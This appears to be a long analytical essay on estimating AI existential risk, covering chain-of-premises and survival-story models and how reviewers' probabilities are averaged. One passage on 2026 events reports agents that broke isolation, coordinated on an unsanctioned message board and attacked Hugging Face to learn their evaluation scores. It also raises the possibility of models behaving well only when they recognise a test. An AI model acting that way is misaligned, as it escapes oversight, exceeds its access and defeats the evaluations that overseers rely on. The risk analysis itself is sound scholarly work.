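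She compares this to arguing that nobody could build a good image generator, because it would have to learn what hands and birds look like and which colours and compositions people find pleasing, and it would surely fail at something. But image generators exist, because a system that learns one of these things well tends to learn the others too. The pessimist calls her question stupid and never answers it.

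The comparison shows that a long list of separate problems can have one solution, but not that alignment is like this. Also, developers could correct an image generator that drew bad hands, whereas the pessimist worries about failures that nobody gets a chance to correct.

One reader suggested looking at the developers' record with earlier problems. If they keep discovering problems only after they occur, and fix them one by one, they will probably fail to prevent the next one too. If they have prevented every low-stakes problem in advance, or if the system doesn't produce such problems, there is more reason to hope that they will avoid a high-stakes one. In the example with five requirements, this record is evidence about which of the two worlds we are in, and an estimator can get it before the dangerous step.

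### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues also start from survival, but in their model any one success is enough. They describe four "survival stories":

- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
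- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of meaningful control over one's own life as destruction, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of the four stories in order, their formula is

P(doom) = P(T) × P(C given T) × P(A given T and C) × P(O given T, C and A)

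This is a chain estimate of catastrophe, like Carlsmith's, but each step is the failure of a safeguard. The paper calculates the risk for several imaginary people, using the following chances that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
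| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each failure is nine times as likely as the strong optimist does, and so thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance would have to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of saving humanity in the remaining 20% of futures to keep the risk at 5% or less. Cappelen and colleagues think such confidence is hard to justify given the obstacles to each story.

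The calculation is right, but the 5% depends on the number of survival stories listed. The moderate optimist's 6.25% comes from multiplying four 50% chances, and a fifth story at 50% would cut it to about 3%. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Dung proposes a possible fifth story, in which many superhuman AI systems exist at once. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they are happy to add this story, which they describe as a world where aligned systems hold back misaligned ones. They also accept Dung's point that their method gives an upper bound on the risk if it leaves out survival stories.

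They doubt that the bound is far too high. They argue that someone who lists the obvious reasons a friend might skip a party will usually have included the real one. But people know a lot about why friends skip parties and nothing about how civilisations survive AI. Carlsmith's 5% and one of these figures also can't serve as lower and upper limits on the same risk, because his estimate covers power-seeking AI up to 2070 and theirs covers all destruction by AI for thousands of years.

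Positive dependence raises the risk in this model, because catastrophe happens only if all four stories fail. If each has a 60% chance of failing, independently of the others, the risk is 13%. If each instead has a 90% chance of failing in a dangerous world and a 30% chance in a safer one, and both worlds are equally likely, the risk is 33%.

Cappelen and colleagues condition each failure on the earlier ones, so their formula can include dependence between failures. They call the challenges to the four stories structurally independent, but they also say that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For example, AI systems that are in strategic conflict with humanity will be harder to align and to control. The moderate optimist should then hesitate to give oversight the same 50% chance of success if alignment has already failed. Lowering that chance to 30% raises the risk from 6.25%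 to 8.75%.

The success of one safeguard can also cause another to fail. They imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they suggest preparing to use any accident to build support for a ban.

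In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) argues that the four stories don't protect against every kind of danger. She uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between a sudden catastrophe and one that follows years of accumulating harm. A technical plateau might prevent the sudden kind, but many weaker AI systems could still make society fragile enough to collapse. This matters most to people who rely on a plateau for safety. If a plateau still left a 1% chance of collapse, the strong optimist's risk would rise from 0.01% to about 0.9%.

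Vredenburgh also thinks an accident is less likely to lead to a ban if the danger builds up slowly. Before a financial crisis, banks that run short of cash can borrow from other banks, so these shortages don't prompt stricter regulation until the whole system is close to breaking. A society weakened by AI might similarly absorb every shock until one is too big. She suggests testing how well social systems would cope with shocks, much as central banks run stress tests.

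Cappelen and colleagues reply that if fairly weak AI leads to extinction over hundreds of years, there was no technical plateau by their definition, because the AI was powerful enough to destroy humanity. This keeps the formula valid but makes a plateau less likely, because AI would have to stay too weak to cause even a slow catastrophe. Anyone who had estimated only the chance that AI stays too weak for a takeover should now give a plateau a lower probability.

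### Required or replaceable

Soares structures his estimate so differently from Cappelen and colleagues because they disagree about whether one safeguard can replace another. The table shows how much this matters for five safeguards that each have a 60% chance of working. The last column uses the two equally likely worlds, one where each safeguard works 90% of the time and one where each works 30% of the time.

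| Safeguards that have to work | Risk if they are independent | Risk if they share a hidden factor |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 92% | 70% |
| At least three | 32% | 42% |
| At least one | 1% | 8% |

The hidden factor lowers the risk if at least four of the five safeguards must work, and raises it if three or fewer are enough. But as with Barrett and Baum's "AND/OR?" gate, how many safeguards must work matters far more than the dependence between them. If all five are required, an estimator who gets every probability right but assumes one is enough will be off by more than 60 percentage points.

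Few real sets of safeguards fit either extreme. Soares admits that some of his requirements trade off against each other, since a good enough technical solution might make up for badly run teams or poor global coordination, so his list doesn't fully fit the top row. Safeguards that look replaceable may also share a requirement, in which case a list like Cappelen and colleagues' doesn't fully fit the bottom row.

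Dung and Mai (2025) examine this second possibility in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten alignment techniques each fail 10% of the time and any one is enough, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation.

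One such condition is that developers won't accept the drawbacks of making a system safe, such as weaker performance. If every technique has drawbacks and there is a 20% chance that developers reject them all, the risk is at least 20%, however many techniques researchers invent. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how often techniques fail together, but it gives estimators something specific to check. They recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, even over some that fail less often.

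Whether one safeguard can replace another also depends on how long it has to last. A thirty-year ban on powerful AI would make alignment unnecessary until the ban ended, when people would need to renew it or have solved alignment. In Soares's list, extra time is valuable mainly because researchers can use it to solve alignment, whereas Cappelen and colleagues count a ban as a survival story only if it protects humanity for thousands of years.

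The same is true of oversight, which has to work every year. If it has a 0.1% chance of failing each year and any failure is fatal, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 63%. Suppose there is a second, equally reliable safeguard, and people can repair either one unless both fail in the same year. If the two fail independently, the risk over 1,000 years is only about 0.1%. If one failure in ten also causes the other safeguard to fail, the risk is nearly 10%.

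## Published AI risk estimates recalculated

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers to review Carlsmith's report, and twelve of them made their probabilities public. Carlsmith collected these in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The reviewers were all judging the same argument, but their overall probabilities range from 0.00002% to above 77%, a nearly four-million-fold difference.

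Carlsmith's team picked a few reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report in one direction or the other, and found the rest by various routes, so the reviewers are not a random sample. Averages of their numbers describe only this small group, but they show how much the choice of averaging method matters with real estimates.

### Stated totals and products

Nine reviewers gave a usable number for all six premises.

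| Reviewer | Systems feasible | Strong incentives | Safe systems much harder | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
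| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Of the other three, Soares combined the argument's premises into three in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the philosopher David Wallace gave no number for the last premise, and an anonymous computer scientist mostly gave limits, such as "above 99%".

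Eight of the nine stated totals match the product of the reviewer's six probabilities, apart from rounding. This is limited evidence of consistency, because a reviewer could have calculated the total by multiplying them. Garfinkel says his 0.4% is just what his separate probabilities imply. He was surprised that it was so small and would have guessed a couple of percent. He suspects that the number of steps biased the result downwards, even if catastrophe does require many things to happen, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible.

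Garfinkel's direct estimate and the superforecasters' were both about five times the product of their step probabilities. The superforecasters' gap could have come from combining the medians of different people. Garfinkel's is easier to interpret because he made both estimates himself, but it still doesn't show which one was better.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, is the exception in the table. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. He attributed the gap to reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. A summary of his review also mentions an argument for deferring at least a little to pessimists.

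Kokotajlo's total could be right in two ways. If he keeps his 77% for feasibility and catastrophe happens only through the six premises, the other five have to average about 97% instead of roughly 90%, which would mean he set them too low. Alternatively, his six numbers could all be right, and catastrophe could also happen in nearly two thirds of the futures where the systems are feasible but a later premise fails. Carlsmith's list would then be missing some major routes to catastrophe.

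Soares also thought his product was too low. So did a reader who merged the last three premises and got about 50%, having expected 65–85%. These cases shouldn't be counted as a survey, because people whose products look right to them have little reason to write in about it.

Poor conditioning also can't explain most of the disagreement between Thorstad and Kokotajlo, who hold different views about AI. Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, and his later probabilities assume that they are. He may well have revised those probabilities too little to account for such an unlikely assumption. But his first three probabilities multiply to 0.015%, so his total couldn't exceed that even if he gave every later step 100%.

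### Averaging the steps or averaging the people

Anyone using all nine sets of numbers has to choose how to combine them. Neither Carlsmith nor the reviewers have endorsed the averages below, which are newly calculated from the published figures.

Averaging the nine reviewers' answers to each of the six premises and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%, twice as much. The median of the nine products is 3.5%.

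The first method gives the risk for an imaginary forecaster who takes the estimate for each step from a different reviewer, chosen at random. This forecaster might combine Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment with Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment. But a real reviewer who expects alignment to be hard usually also expects people to have trouble regaining control, because both answers depend on the same view of the world.

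To explain the missing half, suppose that one of the nine reviewers is right about everything and that each is equally likely to be the one. If a premise comes true, each reviewer's credibility changes in proportion to the probability they gave it. The second column shows the averages when the reviewers' answers on the next premise are weighted by their updated credibility.

| Premise | Plain average | Average weighted by success on earlier premises |
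|---|---|---|
| Systems feasible | 62% | 62% |
| Strong incentives | 67% | 64% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 52% | 62% |
| High-impact failures | 58% | 66% |
| Disempowerment | 53% | 74% |
| Catastrophe | 84% | 94% |
| Product | 5.6% | 11.2% |

This calculation works like the earlier example with two possible worlds, but it uses nine worlds and real people's estimates. By the fifth premise, Kokotajlo and Lifland together hold about 59% of the weight because they gave high probabilities to most of the earlier premises. The plain averages are good answers to six separate questions, but they aren't conditional on one another, even though each reviewer's own estimates are supposed to be.

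The weighted average for incentives is slightly lower than the plain average. Thorstad and the anonymous software engineer were both fairly confident that the systems would be feasible but doubtful about the incentives, so their low estimates for incentives get more weight if the systems do prove feasible.

The 11.2% is sensitive to which reviewers are included. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates account for nearly three quarters of it, and without them the first method gives 2.8% and the second gives 3.9%. Leaving out only Thorstad's estimate gives 7.8% and 12.6%. The second method gives the higher answer each time, but the size of the gap depends heavily on who reviewed the report.

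Using the median does not avoid the problem. It is useful to know the middle reviewer's estimate, but someone who considers all nine reviewers equally likely to be right should estimate 11.2%. Kokotajlo's 44% alone contributes almost five percentage points of that, even with only a one in nine chance of being right.

### Correlation between people

AronT blames low estimates on poor conditioning and used the same reviews as evidence. AronT converted the probabilities to log-odds, a scale on which the gap between 0.1% and 1% is about as large as the gap between 50% and 90%, and calculated how strongly the reviewers' answers to each pair of premises were correlated. To include more people, AronT filled in the numbers that Soares had merged. Most of the correlations were positive. AronT warns that the result deserves almost no trust as a statistical test, because there are few reviewers and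 the correlations aren't independent.

Repeating the calculation with only the nine complete reviews gives positive correlations for ten of the fifteen pairs, or twelve if Thorstad is left out. The results support AronT's two main examples reasonably well. The correlation between alignment being hard and disempowerment is 0.93 with Thorstad and 0.79 without him, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation between strong incentives and high-impact failures is about 0.66 with or without him. Nine reviewers is a very small sample, and adding three or four with other views could change any of these figures.

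Even a reliable correlation between people's answers would be only indirect evidence about mistakes within one person's estimate. If a pessimist gives every step 90% and an optimist gives every step 30%, the answers for different steps are perfectly correlated across the two people. But neither has made a mistake if each is sure of those numbers and that the steps are independent. The optimist already gives the first step a 30% chance, so seeing it happen would be no reason to revise the estimate for the second.

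People make this mistake when they are unsure which view of AI risk is right and don't update, after each step, how likely they think each view is. The correlation across people's estimates can look the same whether or not anyone makes the mistake.

The spread of the reviewers' estimates offers a hint in AronT's favour. When estimating disempowerment, a reviewer who doubts that alignment is hard must suppose that it is. This should remove part of the disagreement with the pessimists and bring the estimates closer together, but they range from 0.5% to 95% for disempowerment, compared with 25% to 90% for feasibility. However, the reviewers may have good reasons, unrelated to alignment, to disagree about whether AI systems could win a conflict with humanity. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to ask each reviewer how their disempowerment estimate would change if alignment turned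 out to be easy.

### Does uncertainty make the risk lower?

Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, drew an almost opposite lesson from Carlsmith's chain. Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that we probably live in a low-risk world because catastrophe requires so many steps. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if people build artificial general intelligence, and it offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimate.

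Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. They gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's premises with no 2070 deadline. Bates then applied a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in 2018 to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picks a random respondent's answer to the first question, then separately picks a random respondent's answer to the second, and so on. It multiplies the answers to get one possible level of risk, and repeats this 5,000 times.

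The median of the 5,000 results was a little under 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Multiplying the survey's answers without allowing for this spread gave 18.7%, but Bates's headline estimate, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

Bates is right that low answers matter more than high ones in such a simulation. Five steps at 60% and one at 100% multiply to 7.8%, but changing the 100% to 10% lowers the result to 0.8%. No other step can make up for the 10%, because no probability can exceed 100%. If people's answers vary a lot, most random combinations contain at least one very low number.

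The 1.6% is a geometric mean, which can be far lower than the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. In 2,000 possible futures, half at each level of risk, catastrophe occurs in one of the first thousand and 300 of the second, or about 15% of the total. The geometric mean of the two risks is only 1.7%. A person deciding how much to worry should use 15%, even though the lower risk is just as likely as the higher one.

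Bates treats the 42 answers as descriptions of different worlds we might live in, so the plain average is the right way to combine them. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, one commenter asked whether any meaning of probability would justify taking a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another replied that the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, with several exceptions. That may be true, but it would apply to the 42 answers only if they were opinions about one world.

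A single sceptic can also lower the geometric mean sharply. For the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report it is 1.2%, but leaving out Thorstad raises it to 4.7%. The plain average of their products rises only from 11.2% to 12.6%.

The other problem is that the simulation draws each answer separately, which assumes that uncertainty about one step is independent of uncertainty about the next. It can therefore combine one respondent's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about control. When draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the simulation has the same expected result as averaging each step across respondents and then multiplying. For the nine reviewers this would be 5.6%, half of the estimate from keeping each person's answers together. Bates had complete answers from each respondent and could have drawn each person's answers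 as a set.

Correlating the answers would not necessarily have made low-risk worlds rarer. Four of the nine reviewers gave step estimates that multiply to less than 3%. Correlation spreads the totals out, so there can be more worlds with almost no risk as well as more with a very high risk. Bates thinks the main practical lesson is to find out which kind of world we live in, which seems a good lesson whichever average people prefer.

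The same problem can arise within a single person's estimates. Carlsmith's range runs from about 0.1% with all his low-end probabilities to about 40% with all his high-end ones. These extremes differ by a factor of 400, though the low and high numbers for a typical premise differ by a factor of less than three. It would be very unlikely for all six to be high or all six to be low if his uncertainties were independent, but quite likely if they all came from the same doubt about how the world works.

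If he thought the low, central and high sets of probabilities were equally likely to be right, his overall estimate would be the average of 0.1%, 5.1% and 40%, which is 15%, or three times his central estimate. He never gave them equal weight, and he may have considered the high set far-fetched. But anyone who reports a central estimate with a wide range should check whether that estimate is an average over the range or just the product of typical values for each step.

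### Carlsmith's chain in December 2026

Carlsmith's first premise requires AI to beat the best humans only at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or engineering. AI agents now do better than the best humans at some research tasks, and companies plainly have strong incentives to build and deploy them. Whether these systems also understand power well enough to meet the first premise is debatable. If they do, the first two premises are true, and the rest of Carlsmith's chain gives

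40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%

That is nearly double his original 5.1%. The same change to the nine reviews gives a median of 8% and an average of 20%. Giving more weight to the reviewers who were more confident of the first two premises raises the average to 28%.

These figures keep the probabilities of the later premises unchanged, although the systems arrived more than forty years before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. His 40% probability that alignment would be much harder was an average over arrival dates up to 2070. Early arrival gives researchers less time to prepare and leaves more time before the deadline for something to go wrong, so an estimator might reasonably raise all the later probabilities except the last.

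In the comments on the reviews, Kokotajlo read Carlsmith's figures as giving such systems about a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. His own figure was 50%, or 2.5 times as high. Carlsmith replied that the difference could matter for decisions, especially if the risk is a lot higher when the systems come early. If the systems do arrive by 2030, someone who had given Kokotajlo's whole view a 10% chance of being right, and Carlsmith's 90%, should raise Kokotajlo's to about 22%. With Carlsmith's and Kokotajlo's own numbers for the last four premises, this change raises the estimate from 15% to 21%.

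This update is only as reliable as the connection between accurately forecasting AI progress and accurately forecasting what AI will do. The reviews suggest that this connection is weak. The anonymous software engineer put feasibility at 90% but the total risk at 2%, and the anonymous computer scientist put them at more than 99% and below 0.001%. Both were also right about feasibility, but they expected people to cope.

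Events in 2026 bear more directly on the later premises, but not all in one direction. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation would score them.

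The agents gained access nobody had meant them to have, which is some evidence that safe systems are hard to build. Isolation also failed for a whole group of agents at once, as happens in a common-cause failure. However, the damage was far below the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and people found out what had happened. Warning shots like this could lead to better safeguards.

Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This should raise the probability of the third premise, since a leading developer with strong reasons to succeed had produced a model it considered insufficiently aligned. It should lower the probability of the fourth, which requires somebody to deploy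 such a system, because the tests found the problem and OpenAI acted on the results. However, the tests might miss a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

How much this changes the total depends on whether the failures mainly reveal danger or provoke a response. The numbers in the last two rows are illustrative.

| Reading of the evidence | Safe systems much harder | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Total, with 95% for the last premise |
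|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's numbers from 2021 | 40% | 65% | 40% | 9.9% |
| Failures reveal danger, and people react little | 60% | 75% | 50% | 21% |
| Failures reveal danger, and people react strongly | 60% | 50% | 35% | 10% |

In the last row, the reaction almost exactly offsets the bad news about alignment. Someone who updated only the third premise and kept Carlsmith's other numbers would get 15%.

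Carlsmith's later statements suggest that 9.9% is too low for his own views. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. If he still gave the first two premises a combined 52%, the estimate with those two treated as true would rise from 9.9% to more than 19%. If he instead became almost certain of the first two and changed nothing else, that estimate would stay at about 10%. He didn't publish a new set of six numbers, so readers can't tell which applies. His statement in late 2025 that the probability of destroying humanity's future is "double-digit" fits both.

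### The dispute over 2.6%

The choice between averaging steps and averaging people also comes up in the debate over Bentham's Bulldog's five-stage estimate of 2.6%. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he admits that many people he respects give much higher figures. He puts the philosopher Toby Ord at about 10%, the researcher Carl Shulman at 20% and Lifland at a third. He then asks whether he would bet at 10 to 1 that Shulman's figure is unreasonable. If he would, and if Shulman's 20% is the alternative, weighting the two figures at those odds should raise his estimate from 2.6% to 4.2%.

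He acknowledges that this kind of doubt raises a low estimate more than it lowers it, because allowing for a small chance that the pessimists are right adds a lot to the estimate, while the same chance that the risk is zero hardly reduces it. He answers that an outside view of each step would still leave considerable uncertainty about many of them, so the total would be near his own.

Harms called this move nonsense, and part of the problem is visible in the reviewers' numbers. Deferring to other people one step at a time gave 5.6%, while deferring to each person's whole view gave 11.2%. Bentham's Bulldog could still decide that the pessimists deserve very little weight, but he can't benefit from their opinions by consulting them separately at every stage.

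Bentham's Bulldog wrote in his review that even a 90% chance of things going wrong at each of five stages gives only a 59% chance of doom. A reader made a related objection, saying that mistakes in the five predictions were probably correlated and asking why he combined them as if they were independent. Multiplying the 90% figures is correct if they are conditional, as he says his own are. But the reader is right that he could be wrong about all the stages for the same reason. If he gave a 10% chance that the right figure for every stage was 90%, and a 90% chance that his own numbers were right, his total would be 8.2%.

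In his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms also accused Bentham's Bulldog of counting evidence twice. Bentham's Bulldog lists the ability to direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning as one reason for optimism at the third stage. But that stage matters only if ordinary training, which includes reinforcement learning, has already failed.

Another reader pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used the name of one training technique as shorthand for current alignment methods in general, and Harms accepted the correction. This broader meaning arguably makes the double counting worse, because if ordinary training, the second stage, already includes everything developers do now, fewer methods remain for the third. Some do remain, such as lie detectors for AI and help with alignment research from AI systems themselves, so 70% isn't impossible, but it has to be justified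 by those methods.

Harms suggested merging the two stages. A 70% chance of success, then another 70% chance if the first stage fails, gives alignment a 91% chance overall. Bentham's Bulldog might not have said 91% if asked for a single estimate. If he had said 80%, the total risk would have been 5.8%.

Harms considered the stage in which people catch dangerous AI systems and shut them down, and split the chance of avoiding catastrophe there into steps. He argued that a shutdown saves humanity only if the AI is scary and people notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. Five steps at 80% each multiply to 33%, well below the 60% that Bentham's Bulldog gave. Using 33% raises Bentham's Bulldog's total risk estimate to about 4.4%.

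A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that this gets the logic backwards, because doom requires every stage to go wrong and is avoided if any one goes right. That is true of the five stages, but a single way of surviving can still require several things to happen, just as one kind of cancer can need several causes. The better reply to Harms is that his five steps to a shutdown depend heavily on one another. If an AI is frightening enough for everyone to notice, people are much more likely to band together, and if they win, they have good reason to impose a ban. Giving each step 80% "because that sounds reasonable" would repeat the mistake Harms criticises. With conditional probabilities of 80%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 95%, the chance of a successful shutdown is 58%, almost the figure Bentham's Bulldog gave.

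Harms's remaining complaint was that the chain leaves out some routes to catastrophe. A single rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned, people might gradually lose their influence, or something nobody has listed might happen. He also mentioned people using aligned AI to do something terrible, though he acknowledged that Bentham's Bulldog had estimated this separately, at about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI in ways other than misalignment. Adding that to the chain gives nearly 11%, if the two don't overlap. The five stages the two men argued over therefore account for only about a quarter of the risk Bentham's Bulldog accepts.
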